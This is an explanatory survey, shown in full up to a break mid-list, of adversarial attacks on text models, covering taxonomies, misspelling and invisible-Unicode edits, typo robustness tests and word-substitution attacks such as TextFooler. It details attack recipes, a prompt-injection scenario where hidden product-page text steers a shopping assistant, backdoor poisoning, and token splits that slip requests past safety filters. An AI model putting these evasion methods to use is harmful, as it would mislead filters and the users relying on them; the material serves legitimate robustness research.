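# Adversarial attacks on text models, classified by what is changed, what access is needed and what the attacker wants

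## What is an adversarial attack on a text model, and how are such attacks classified?

An adversarial attack on a text model is an attempt to make the model fail using text written or altered for that purpose. The text is called an adversarial example, and any change made to a harmless original to produce it is called a perturbation. Possible targets include spam filters, sentiment classifiers, translation systems and chatbots. The perturbation can be very small. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a film review that told readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack. Replacing "film" with "films" reversed a sentiment classifier's prediction.

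Some motives are commercial. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*, point to apps that turn the sentiment of customer reviews into recommendation scores. Someone who can make the sentiment model misclassify altered reviews can lower a competitor's score or raise a shoddy product's score. Researchers run the same kinds of attack on their own models to test how robust they are.

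### What a text model takes in and gives out

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, and usually gives a probability for each label. For example, a sentiment classifier should label the invented restaurant review "The service was terrible and we will not return" as negative. If it outputs "positive", anyone who reads the review can tell that the label is wrong.

A language model outputs text. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) describes the design behind most chatbots as next-word prediction. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. Software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. Failure is harder to define for such a model, because a question or a request for a summary has many acceptable answers.

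Neither kind of model processes text directly. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in some models, single characters. It then turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, describe two common ways to produce these vectors. One-hot encoding gives each token a vector as long as the whole vocabulary, with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. An embedding is a much shorter vector of real numbers, learned from data so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors.

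Images need no such translation, and this makes them easier to attack unnoticed. A pixel is already a number on a fine scale, so an attacker who knows the model can nudge every pixel by an amount too small to see. The fast gradient sign method, a standard attack on image classifiers, adds to a picture *x* the perturbation

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

where *J* is the loss, a measure of how far the model's output lies from the correct label *y*. The gradient ∇ₓ*J* tells the attacker, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker raises the loss. The number ε is the amount by which each pixel moves. If ε is small enough, the picture looks the same to a person while the loss climbs.

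Text can't be nudged that slightly, because no word lies a thousandth of a step away from "terrible". An attacker can add η to the embedding of "terrible", but the resulting point will usually match no word, so nobody can type it. The attacker has to change whole characters or words instead. A reader can in principle see every such change, and Zhang and colleagues add that it may also alter the meaning, which changing a single pixel does not. Without "not", for example, the review would mean that the customer is coming back.

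Counting the changes does not show how much they alter the meaning. The versions with "dreadful" and "excellent" each differ from the original review by one word. Wang and colleagues object to borrowing the count of altered pixels from image research for this reason, since two edits of equal size can leave one word close to its original meaning and turn another into its opposite.

TextAttack, a software library that reimplements published attacks, includes one that uses look-alike letters and characters that do not display, so the computer receives a different string while the reader may notice nothing. Morris and colleagues' claim that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable is therefore true of the underlying character sequences, but less so of what appears on a screen.

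### A formal definition

If an attacker cannot make changes invisible, something else has to limit what counts as an attack. Otherwise, replacing an entire negative review with praise would count as a success if the model's label changed to "positive". Morris and colleagues propose a definition that requires a successful attack to achieve a goal and satisfy a set of constraints.

Let *F* be a model that maps inputs to outputs, and let *x* be an input that *F* handles correctly. The attacker searches for an altered text x_adv such that

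G(F, x_adv) is true, and C₁(x, x_adv), …, Cₙ(x, x_adv) are all true.

The goal function *G* checks whether the model has failed in the way the attacker wanted. Each constraint *C*ᵢ compares the altered text with the original and checks whether the alteration stays within some limit. Because *x* must be an input the model got right, the definition excludes mistakes the model would have made anyway.

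The content of *G* depends on the task. An untargeted attack on a classifier succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label chosen by the attacker. These goals are the same when the only labels are positive and negative. Attacks on translation have more varied goals, such as changing every word of the output or forcing a chosen word into it. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which changing the English input from "Save me it's over 100°F" to "Save me it's over 102°F" makes the German translation report a temperature of 22°C. The attack achieves its goal of planting that temperature in the output, but it violates any constraint that the input keep its meaning. Whether it counts as a success therefore depends on which constraints the attacker has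 accepted.

Morris and colleagues sort constraints into four kinds and illustrate them by damaging the opening line of Shakespeare's Sonnet 18, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

A semantics constraint requires the altered text to keep the original meaning, so changing "a summer's day" to "a winter's day" breaks it. A grammaticality constraint forbids new grammatical errors, such as "Shall I compares thee". An overlap constraint limits how much the characters of the two texts may differ, for instance by capping the edit distance, which is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Adding many digits, symbols and repeated letters to the line breaks this constraint, even if a patient reader can still make it out. A non-suspicion constraint requires the text to look unaltered. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?"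 keeps the meaning and the grammar, but a reader who knows Shakespeare would suspect that someone had changed the line.

The constraints on an attack depend on the attacker's goal. A student trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar. Someone who uploads an illegal copy of a book does not need to avoid suspicion, because the people downloading it know that the file has been altered and do not mind as long as the meaning is preserved. What looks suspicious also depends on the context. A sentence that passes in a small child's homework may look odd in an academic paper.

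Attackers also use the semantics constraint as a stand-in for validity, the condition that human readers would still give the altered text its original label. Text that keeps its meaning usually keeps its correct label, but Morris and colleagues give an exception. If the task is to tell Modern English from Early Modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. A model that changed its label would then be right, and the altered text would not be an adversarial example. In automatic attacks, software checks whether the constraints are met, and its results may differ from a reader's judgment.

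The definition also assumes that there is an original text, *x*. When an attacker writes a text from scratch, there is no *x* to compare it with, so constraints based on that comparison don't apply. The goal function still applies, and so do conditions on the new text alone, such as that it read like ordinary prose.

### One review, altered four ways

The four invented versions of the restaurant review below show the main sizes of perturbation. Whether any of them makes a given model fail depends on the model.

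| Unit changed | Altered text | The change |
|---|---|---|
| Character | The service was terrib1e and we will not return | The digit 1 replaces the letter l |
| Word | The service was dreadful and we will not return | A synonym replaces "terrible" |
| Phrase or sentence (paraphrase) | We will not be going back after such terrible service | New wording and word order, same content |
| Sentence (insertion) | The service was terrible and we will not return. The film we saw afterwards was wonderful. | The original stays whole; an irrelevant sentence follows it |

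A person asked about the restaurant would call every version negative, so all four are valid, but they test different constraints. Morris and colleagues note that misspelling attacks drop the requirement for correct form and rely on readers to work out the intended word, while paraphrase attacks drop the requirement for overlap, since a good paraphrase may share few characters with its source. Synonym substitution is meant to satisfy all four constraints. The inserted sentence leaves the complaint unchanged but adds a new statement, so whether the meaning stays the same is a matter of judgement.

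### Three axes of classification

The table sorts the altered reviews only by the unit changed. Attacks differ more broadly in three ways: what the attacker changes and where the change enters the system, what access the attacker has to the model, and what the attacker wants.

In security, an "attack surface" is all the places where an attacker can interfere with a system. For text models, the term covers two separate things, the perturbation unit (character, word, phrase or sentence) and the entry point, where the attacker's text reaches the system. The entry point may be the user's own input, a document the system reads while doing its work, or the data from which the model learns. Shayegani and colleagues call the entry point the injection source and treat it separately from the attacker's access and goals.

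Their example of a shopping assistant shows why the distinction matters. Bob uses a language model in his browser to help him shop. Charlie, a dishonest seller, hides adversarial text in his product page, which makes the assistant more likely to recommend his product. Charlie never types anything into Bob's assistant. He could instead have typed the same words into a chatbot himself, as its user, without endangering Bob. He could also have planted them on websites where a developer would later collect training data. The text is the same in all three cases, but they differ in who can carry out the attack, when it takes effect and who suffers from it.

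Attacks differ in how much access they need to the model. At one end of the range is white-box access, where the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients. At the other end, the attacker has never examined the model. Attacks also differ in their aim. An attack on integrity tries to produce a wrong output, while an attack on availability tries to make the service slow or unusable.

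For example, suppose someone posts the "dreadful" version of the review on a site that displays a sentiment score beside each comment, hoping the complaint will count as praise. Under these headings, this is a word-level attack on integrity, made through user input by someone who can see the model's scores.

These classifications are not fully independent. A gradient-based attack needs white-box access to some model, though not necessarily the target. Some attacks also use more than one entry point. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker plants a trigger pattern in the training data and later includes it in an input to cause the failure.

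### From spam filters to a government standard

The security half of this scheme predates most work on neural networks for text. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classifies attacks on learning systems along three axes, using network intrusion detection as its main example. The first axis, influence, separates causative attacks, which alter the training process through the training data, from exploratory attacks, which only probe the trained system. The second, specificity, ranges from targeted attacks on one particular input to indiscriminate attacks, which aim to cause any error of a general kind. The third, security violation, separates integrity attacks, which let intrusions pass as normal traffic, from availability attacks, which cause so many missed intrusions and false alarms that the system becomes useless.

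Four years later, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, applied the axes to email spam and counted at least eight (2³) classes of attack. Several of their imagined spammers carry out adversarial attacks on text in the modern sense. One replaces common spam words with rarer synonyms. Another manipulates the training data. He wants to send a sales pitch that reads "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!", so he first sends a harmless message, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two messages are identical to a filter that only checks which words occur, so once it has learned from the harmless one, the sales pitch is more likely to get through.

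These definitions suited filters, which make two kinds of mistakes, letting bad things in and keeping good things out. Translation systems and chatbots make other kinds of mistakes. The survey *SoK* (2016) used broader definitions, in which attacks on integrity induce outputs of the adversary's choosing and attacks on availability prevent access to meaningful outputs. It also sorted attacks by whether they occur during training or inference (the use of the finished model).

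The other half of the scheme, the unit of text, came from researchers who were adapting image attacks to language. Survey writers disagree about who began this work. In two surveys from 2019, Zhang and colleagues credit Jia and Liang (2017) with the first adversarial examples for neural networks on text tasks, while Wang and colleagues credit Papernot and others (2016). Both surveys classify attacks by the unit of text, which they call granularity. Wang and colleagues divide attacks into character-level, word-level and sentence-level. Zhang and colleagues use granularity as one of five criteria, along with access to the model, the application, the attacker's target and the type of network under attack.

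Zhang and colleagues cite the 2010 taxonomy as a forerunner, but they define a perturbation as a change to a model's input at the test stage, after training has finished. This definition excludes the spammer who prepares the filter with harmless messages.

He reappears in the scheme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that publishes technical standards. NIST issued its first guidelines on such attacks in January 2024. The March 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks along five dimensions: the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, the attacker's goals, the attacker's capabilities and access, and the attacker's knowledge. The type of system is either predictive, such as a classifier, or generative, such as a chatbot. Attacks on predictive systems aim to break availability,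 integrity or privacy. Attacks on generative systems can have a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting round the owner's restrictions on the system's outputs.

The four capabilities listed for generative systems correspond closely to entry points. An attacker with query access can submit inputs, one with resource control can alter documents or web pages that the model will read, one with training data control can alter the training data, and one with model control can change the model's parameters. The scheme also classifies an attack's route separately from its purpose, so indirect prompt injection, which places instructions in material that a model will read, appears under availability, integrity and privacy.

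The five dimensions of the NIST taxonomy do not include the size of the piece of text that the attacker changes. Vassilev and colleagues intend the taxonomy to apply to images, sound and tables as much as to language, and they note mainly that text is discrete and that adversarial examples have to respect its meaning. The taxonomy does not distinguish a misspelling from a paraphrase, since both may be evasion attacks with the same access and the same goal. The 2019 surveys separate the two but include little on where a text enters the system, so a full description of an attack on a text model needs both kinds of classification.

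### Sorting whole attacks or sorting their parts

All these schemes classify whole attacks. Roth and colleagues object that this exaggerates the differences between attacks, because many published methods differ in only one component, and a trivial change can move a method to another class. They propose classifying the components instead.

TextAttack describes every attack by four parts. The goal function determines whether the attack has succeeded, and the constraints determine which changes are allowed. These are the *G* and *C*ᵢ of the formal definition. The attacker looks for a text that satisfies them using the other two parts. The transformation generates candidates, for example every synonym of a given word, and the search method decides which candidates to try and in what order.

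Three well-known attacks look like this when TextAttack takes them apart:

| Attack | Goal | Constraints | Transformation | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Any wrong label, or a chosen one | Edit distance | Insert, delete, swap or substitute characters | Most influential words first |
| TextFooler | Any wrong label | Word similarity, same part of speech, sentence similarity | Replace a word with a near neighbour in an embedding | Most influential words first |
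| GeneticAttack | Any wrong label | Share of words changed, fluency, word similarity | Replace a word with a near neighbour in an embedding | Genetic algorithm |

TextFooler and GeneticAttack both replace words, so they belong together when attacks are classified by unit of text. But TextFooler shares its search method with DeepWordBug, whereas GeneticAttack uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of altered texts, combines the most promising and repeats the process. Both groupings are valid, but a scheme that puts each attack in a single category can reflect only one of them.

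Differences in how strictly attacks limit word replacements can make comparisons of their success rates misleading. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's, which suggested that it had a better search method. But Morris and colleagues noticed that TextFooler accepted replacements whose word vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original word's, while GeneticAttack required at least 0.75. When they ran both searches under the same constraints, GeneticAttack's was more successful, which showed that TextFooler's apparent advantage had come from its looser constraints. TextAttack's documentation therefore advises against comparing its ready-made attacks as they stand.

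Sorting attacks by their parts is therefore the safer way to compare methods, though it covers less than it may seem to. Roth and colleagues limit their survey to attacks that modify individual tokens and roughly preserve the text's syntax. This excludes most paraphrases and anything written from scratch, although they expect the framework to extend to other kinds of attack. The four parts also describe only how an attacker finds a text, not how the text gets into the system. The recipe for turning "terrible" into "dreadful" is the same whether the result goes into a review form, a web page or a training set.

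## How do spelling changes and other character-level edits mislead a model?

Most published character-level attacks build on four kinds of edit. An insertion could change "terrible" to "terrieble", a deletion to "terible", a swap of neighbouring letters to "terrilbe" and a substitution to "terribke".

"Terribke" is also a keyboard-neighbour typo, because K sits beside L on an English keyboard, so it looks like an accident. Another kind of substitution replaces a letter with a look-alike, such as the digit 1 in "terrib1e". Look-alikes from other alphabets are harder to spot. Many fonts draw one Cyrillic letter exactly like the Latin "a", although computers store the two as different characters. Attackers can also insert invisible characters.

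Over a 26-letter alphabet, a word of *n* letters allows *n* deletions, *n* − 1 swaps, 25*n* substitutions and 26(*n* + 1) insertions, since a new letter can go before the word, after it or between any two letters. For an eight-letter word that makes

8 + 7 + 200 + 234 = 449 single edits.

Some edits produce the same string. "Terrible" has a double r, so deleting either r gives "terible" and swapping them changes nothing. Without such duplicates, 439 strings remain, and hardly any are English words ("terribly" is one). An attacker who makes two edits in a row has more than 200,000 options, even without digits, symbols or foreign letters.

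### What one edit does to the model's input

Character-level edits start to mislead a model when software turns the text into tokens. Many older classifiers split text at spaces and looked up each word's embedding in a fixed dictionary. Every word missing from the dictionary got the same vector, labelled "unknown". Such a classifier therefore treated "terible" and "terribke" as identical, and neither as related to "terrible".

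Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) built the DeepWordBug attack on this weakness in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*. They pointed out that about eight billion seven-letter strings are possible, but a dictionary often holds no more than 50,000 words, so a misspelling rarely matches another known word. The kind of edit they used made little difference to their results, as one would expect if the model treats nearly every misspelling as "unknown".

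Most current language models use a vocabulary of common words and fragments, from which the tokeniser can assemble almost any string. A misspelled word is therefore no longer lost, but it is split into fragments. A tokeniser with a single token for "terrible" might split "terribke" into "ter", "rib" and "ke" (an invented split). The model then receives three vectors instead of one, and it learned the vector for "rib" from texts unrelated to bad service. The split depends on the tokeniser. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) note in *TokSuite* that a tokeniser built from web pages is more likely to have a single token for "teh", because that typo is common online.

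A person who reads "terribke" can still use most of the letters and the rest of the sentence to work out the word. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) cites experiments in which noisy text slowed readers by only 11% and they often did not notice swapped letters.

In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) gave randomly corrupted English text to 18 language models and nine sentence-embedding models, which turn sentences with similar meanings into similar vectors. Replacing one character changed between 2.7 and 3.7 tokens, depending on the tokeniser, while deleting a whole word changed only 1.0 to 1.7.

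The embedding models' scores followed the same pattern. On a test of sentence similarity, they kept 87–89% of their original score when 10% of the words were deleted, but 51–63% when 10% of the characters were replaced. Part of this gap arises because replacing 10% of characters damages about 41% of five-letter words, about four times the share of words lost in the deletion test.

A comparison of four models that Tao and colleagues trained further in the same way gives better evidence for the role of tokenisation. One of them, CANINE, takes single characters as input, so a typo cannot change how its text is split. With 10% of characters replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its score and the other three kept 49–55%, while missing words affected all four about equally. In another test, on nine embedding models, the researchers changed the arrangement of the altered characters but not their number.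 Grouping them into runs of twelve roughly halved the disturbance to the tokens, and the models' results became much more alike.

When word edits and character edits changed the tokens by the same amount, the word edits shifted a model's internal representation about three times as far. This is probably because deleting a word removes information, while a misspelling leaves most of it in the text.

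### Ordinary typing errors in translation

Models that take in characters can also fail badly, as Belinkov and Bisk showed in translation experiments. They tested three systems, all trained on clean text, that translated transcripts of TED talks into English. Char2char worked entirely in characters, charCNN built a vector for each word from its characters, and Nematus used word fragments.

The researchers added four kinds of artificial noise. They swapped two inner letters in every word of four letters or more, scrambled the inner letters, scrambled the whole word, or replaced one letter per word with an adjacent one on the keyboard. They also collected real mistakes from Wikipedia edit histories and language learners' essays, and replaced each word that had a recorded error with a misspelled version. The scores below are for German and use BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches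 a human one on a scale from 0 to 100.

| System | Clean text | Swapped letters | Keyboard typos | Whole words scrambled | Real mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 34.8 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 14.0 |
| char2char | 30.0 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 12.7 |
| Nematus | 34.2 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 10.7 |

Character-based models did slightly better, but their scores still collapsed. A model trained only on correct spelling learns which letters follow which, and a typo breaks those patterns even when every letter is familiar. Keyboard typos affected every word, while the real mistakes replaced only about 40% of the German words, so the higher scores in the last column do not show that human errors are easier to translate.

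Belinkov and Bisk also gave a scrambled German passage to a native speaker who had never seen it before and who translated it without trouble. Given the same passage, char2char produced a sentence that repeatedly described Cambridge University as one of its own most important features. One reader and one passage are weak evidence about people in general.

### Choosing which words to misspell

The noise in those experiments fell on words regardless of their importance. An attacker can do more damage with fewer edits by finding the words on which the model's decision depends. DeepWordBug does this in two steps, using only the scores that the model returns. It first gives each word *x*ᵢ a score such as

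score(*x*ᵢ) = F(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, xₙ) − F(x₁, …, unknown, …, xₙ)

where *F* is the model's score for its original prediction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier rates the review "The service was terrible and we will not return" as 96% likely to be negative. If replacing "terrible" with "unknown" brings this down to 55%, "terrible" scores 0.41. If replacing "service" brings it down to 95%, "service" scores 0.01. The second step is to misspell the highest-scoring words in order until the permitted number of edits runs out.

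Gao and colleagues compared misspelling words chosen by a scoring method with misspelling words chosen at random. Across eight datasets of news, reviews, questions and emails, with a maximum edit distance of 30, the best of their scoring methods cut a word-based classifier's accuracy by an average of 68% of its original value, while random choice cut it by 7%. For a character-based classifier, the figures were 49% and 11%.

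The limit of 30 was high for short texts. News items in one dataset averaged about 41 words, so the attack could misspell nearly three-quarters of the words in an average item. Random choice would then hit many of the same words, so it is surprising that random edits lowered accuracy only from 90.5% to 89.3%, while chosen edits lowered it to 21.3%. The comparison is more convincing for the spam emails, which averaged 190 words, because the attack altered only about 16% of the words in an average email. Random edits lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 67.8%, and chosen edits lowered it to 25.8%.

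DeepWordBug chooses which words to change but misspells them at random. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) also chooses how to misspell them. When the attacker can see only the model's scores, the method finds the most influential sentences, ranks the words within them and tries five changes to each word in turn: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, substituting a look-alike or keyboard neighbour, or replacing the whole word with one of similar meaning. It keeps the change that most lowers the model's confidence in the correct label, then moves on to the next word until the label changes or the text differs too much from the original. To keep words legible, it never deletes or swaps a first or last letter. With white-box access, an attacker can use gradients to pick promising edits, as the HotFlip method does.

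Li and colleagues reported that their TextBugger attack succeeded on every film review they tried against Amazon's sentiment service, within 4.61 seconds, and that human readers correctly recognised 94.9% of the altered texts. They also attacked services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The companies promised fixes in their next versions, so these figures describe the services as they were in 2018. The figures also don't measure misspelling alone, because one of TextBugger's five types of edit substitutes a whole word.

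*ReinforceBug* (2021), which proposes a rival attack, disputes how well TextBugger stays within its limits. In the paper's tests, TextBugger altered more than 59% of the words on average, which the paper considers too many for a user to ignore. It also altered about 98% of the web addresses in a set of tweets. A spam message with a broken link is useless to the spammer even if it gets past the filter, so a success rate that counts such messages is too high.

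### Edits that do not show on the screen

Misspellings have the further drawback that, as Shayegani and colleagues note, spell-checkers catch them easily. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, avoided visible misspellings by attacking the way computers store text. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, covers most of the world's scripts and includes many characters that only control how text is displayed. The attack uses four kinds of edit:

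- An invisible character goes between two letters, so the word looks whole but the software receives an interrupted string.
- A look-alike from another alphabet replaces a letter.
- A control character meant for scripts such as Arabic and Hebrew makes the display show characters in a different order from the stored one.
- An extra letter goes in, followed by a backspace character. The display removes the letter, but the stored text still contains it.

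*What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) applies the same four to program code.

The effect on the model resembles that of a misspelling. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), which tested the attack on systems that check claims against written evidence, explains that the added characters are not in the model's dictionary, so the tokeniser outputs "unknown" or the wrong fragments. The attacker chooses where to put the characters using differential evolution, a search method similar to a genetic algorithm, and keeps the edits that most reduce the model's score for the correct answer. In the fact-checking tests, this search often selected names and main verbs, the words that mattered most to the claim.

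Boucher and colleagues found that three such edits were enough to make most models useless for their task. The attack worked on commercial systems from Microsoft and Google and on open models from Facebook, IBM and Hugging Face, and required no knowledge of how they worked. In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues later used unusual encodings to control which results Google and Bing returned for particular searches.

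Criminals were already using zero-width characters in 2018, when a phishing campaign put them inside malicious web addresses to get past the filters of Microsoft's Office 365. *Fall of Giants* (2021), which describes the campaign, tested such characters against commercial text services shortly before *Bad Characters* appeared.

Whether an edit is invisible depends on the program that displays it. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet-style file. Only 130 were invisible in all three, and the researchers warn that some of those may show up in other programs. The text must also survive transmission. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), invisible and look-alike characters passed intact through SMS and its successor RCS and looked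 the same on Android phones and iPhones, so a spammer could use them in real messages.

### How newer models cope with damaged text

Large language models have seen a lot of misspelled text in training, and they tolerate typos much better than the translation systems of 2017 did. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, using a program that imitates human typing errors in 12 languages. The program hits neighbouring keys, makes more mistakes in longer words and swaps letters only when a typist would use different hands for them. It leaves numbers unchanged so that a maths problem keeps its correct answer. The researchers ran each test without typos and with typos equal to 10%, 40% and 70% of the word count.

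Typos harmed mathematical reasoning more than natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At a 10% typo rate, the Qwen models' inference scores barely changed. On school maths problems, their accuracy fell from about 40% on clean text to about 27% at the highest typo rate, and Gemma's fell from about 48% to 33% at the 40% rate. Mathematical reasoning takes several steps, and a misread word can spoil all the later ones. The test format may also exaggerate the difference, because guessing scores about 33% on the three-answer inference task and almost nothing on the maths problems.

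Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, damaged text much more heavily. They wanted to stop candidates in online exams from pasting questions into a chatbot, so they inserted invisible characters after every letter, space and punctuation mark. With one invisible character after each visible one, "The" becomes six tokens, three of them meaningless. This reduced Qwen3-30B's accuracy on school maths problems from 95.6% to 57.5%, and using three invisible characters reduced it to 2.2%. DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell less, from 94.4% to 88.5% with one and 70.6% with three, so the method protected exam questions less well than the researchers had hoped.

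To separate the effect of splitting words from that of inserting characters, the researchers split clean problems into single-character tokens and added nothing else. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 93.0%, but that of the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B fell from 58.9% to 24.0%. Large models can evidently reassemble words from their letters, and most of the harm to them came from the inserted characters. The tokeniser could add to that harm. When the researchers inserted a visible "A" after each character, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell to 3.2%, lower than with two "A"s, because the tokeniser merged the single "A"s with neighbouring letters. Forcing the tokeniser to treat every character separately removed this anomaly.

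Models seem to learn gradually to recognize the same text when it is split into different tokens. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) changed how a prompt was divided into tokens without changing its text. As OLMo-2 trained, its internal representations of the differently split versions moved closer together in every layer except the last. They never became identical, and an unusual split could still change the model's answer.

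*TokSuite* isolates the effect of the tokeniser. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about a billion parameters with the same design and data sources but different tokenisers, then asked them easy questions in clean and altered forms. With typos, scanning errors and similar noise, the models lost an average of 15% of their accuracy in English and 21% in other languages. With decorative Unicode lettering, such as enclosed letters, they lost an average of 53%. The model with the XGLM tokeniser, which converts such letters to ordinary ones before splitting the text, was the exception and lost only 11%. ByT5, which works with the bytes that encode each character, lost 4% on English spelling and grammar errors, compared with an average of 11%.

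The evidence on whether larger models are more robust is mixed. In *TokSuite*, models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters with the same tokeniser lost 26%, 26% and 22% respectively. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the smallest Gemma models lost 9.9% of their score at a 10% typo rate and the largest lost 3.7%, but the largest Qwen models lost as much as the smallest. Larger size probably helps somewhat, but none of these figures covers the strongest commercial models of 2026.

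### Why random typos do not test resistance to attack

A test with random typos measures how a model does on average, whereas an attacker needs only one edit that works. Suppose that 4 of the 449 possible edits to one word make a classifier fail. A random typo in that word will cause a failure less than 1% of the time, so the classifier will look reliable, but an attacker who can try all 449 edits will always find one that works. The DeepWordBug experiments also found that chosen edits caused more failures than random ones, although they tested older models.

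The effect of random typos depends on how they are generated. Zhao and colleagues tested one Gemma model in four languages, comparing human-like typos with typos generated without regard to keyboard layout. At a 70% typo rate, the model solved 38.8% of the maths problems with human-like typos and 12.0% with the others. The researchers suspect that the model's training data contained similar human errors, but an attacker has no reason to use only common mistakes.

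A poor result under heavy noise is equally hard to interpret. Someone trying to hide a complaint from a sentiment classifier would not misspell 70% of the words, because a reader would notice. A model could therefore fail under that much noise and still withstand every small edit that an attacker would accept. Tao and colleagues treat noise and adversarial attacks separately because attackers tailor their edits to a particular model, so the results differ between models by design.

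A chatbot's tolerance for altered spelling can even help an attacker when a separate filter screens messages first. The attacker wants text that the filter misclassifies but the chatbot can still interpret, and a more tolerant chatbot gives the attacker more such texts to choose from. Splitting unchanged text into unusual tokens can have a similar effect. Jain and colleagues cite 2025 work by Geh and others, who found that such splits could get a request past safety filters while keeping enough of its meaning for the model to respond.

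## How do word substitutions mislead a model?

A word substitution replaces one correctly spelled word with another, so a spell-checker finds nothing to correct and the model receives a familiar vector for every word. The attack works because a classifier learns from its training data how strongly each word, in context, indicates each label, and this strength can differ widely between words that readers consider similar in meaning. For example, "horrific" is close in meaning to "terrible", but fans of horror films may use it as praise, so a classifier trained on film reviews may treat it as weaker evidence of a bad review.

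In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) describe an attack that replaced "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying" wherever it occurred in a short film review, and changed two other words. A classifier had labelled the original review negative with 78% confidence, but it labelled the altered version positive with 60% confidence.

In every word-substitution attack, the attacker must choose which words to replace and what to replace them with. There are far too many possibilities to test them all, so the attacker also needs a search method that combines the two choices.

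### Which words to replace

The usual method is to delete each word in turn and see how far the model's score for the correct label falls. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, define the importance of word *w*ᵢ in a text *x* with the correct label *y* as

I(wᵢ) = F_y(x) − F_y(x without wᵢ)

where F_y is the model's score for *y*. DeepWordBug's score is almost the same, except that it replaces the word with "unknown" instead of deleting it.

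Suppose again that a classifier rates the review "The service was terrible and we will not return" as 96% likely to be negative, and that deleting "terrible" lowers the rating to 58%. The word's score is the difference, 0.38. Deleting "not" lowers the rating to 80% (a score of 0.16), deleting "return" to 89% (0.07) and deleting "service" to 95% (0.01).

If deleting a word changes the predicted label, Jin and colleagues calculate the word's importance by adding the rise in the new label's score to the fall in the correct label's score. With two labels, this doubles the word's importance but leaves the ranking unchanged, because deleting such a word already lowers the correct label's score more than deleting a word that doesn't change the prediction. With three or more labels, it can move a word up the ranking.

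An attacker with white-box access can instead rank the words by the size of the gradient at each one, which takes a single backward pass through the model. Roth and colleagues cite a comparison in which the ranking methods performed about equally well and the gradient method needed the least computation.

Jin and colleagues measured how much the ranking matters by attacking randomly chosen words instead, while keeping the share of changed words the same. They attacked BERT, a Google language model that researchers fine-tune (train further) for particular tasks. On short film reviews, the ranked attack cut the classifier's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, and the random attack cut it only to 68.3%. On news items, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 12.5% with ranking and to 80.8% without.

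Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, found a smaller difference with their own method. On an inference test, their attack cut accuracy from 85.1% to 7.9% when it began with the most important words, to 20.2% in random order and to 27.2% when it began with the least important. However, the random and reversed orders also changed more words (12.2% and 15.0%, against 8.8%), which probably narrowed the difference.

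Deleting one word at a time can underestimate the importance of words that support each other. In a review containing "terrible, awful service", deleting either adjective leaves the other, so both may get low scores. SHAP, a method based on game theory, addresses this by averaging a word's effect over many combinations of the other words. Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, use SHAP to choose which words to attack.

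A high-scoring word may also lack a good replacement. "Terrible" may influence the classifier most, yet every available synonym may be just as negative. CLARE, an attack from *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), therefore finds the best available change at each position first, then ranks those changes instead of the words.

### TextFooler step by step

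Jin and colleagues built their ranking into TextFooler, which became a standard baseline for later attacks. It works as follows:

1. Rank all the words by importance and remove stop words, which are very common words such as "the". Standard lists of stop words include "not", so the attack leaves the negation in the restaurant review alone.
2. Take the highest-ranked word that remains and find up to 50 words with similar vectors.
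3. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech from the original.
4. Put each remaining candidate into the text and discard it if the sentence has changed too much. The Universal Sentence Encoder, a sentence-embedding model, provides the measure of similarity.
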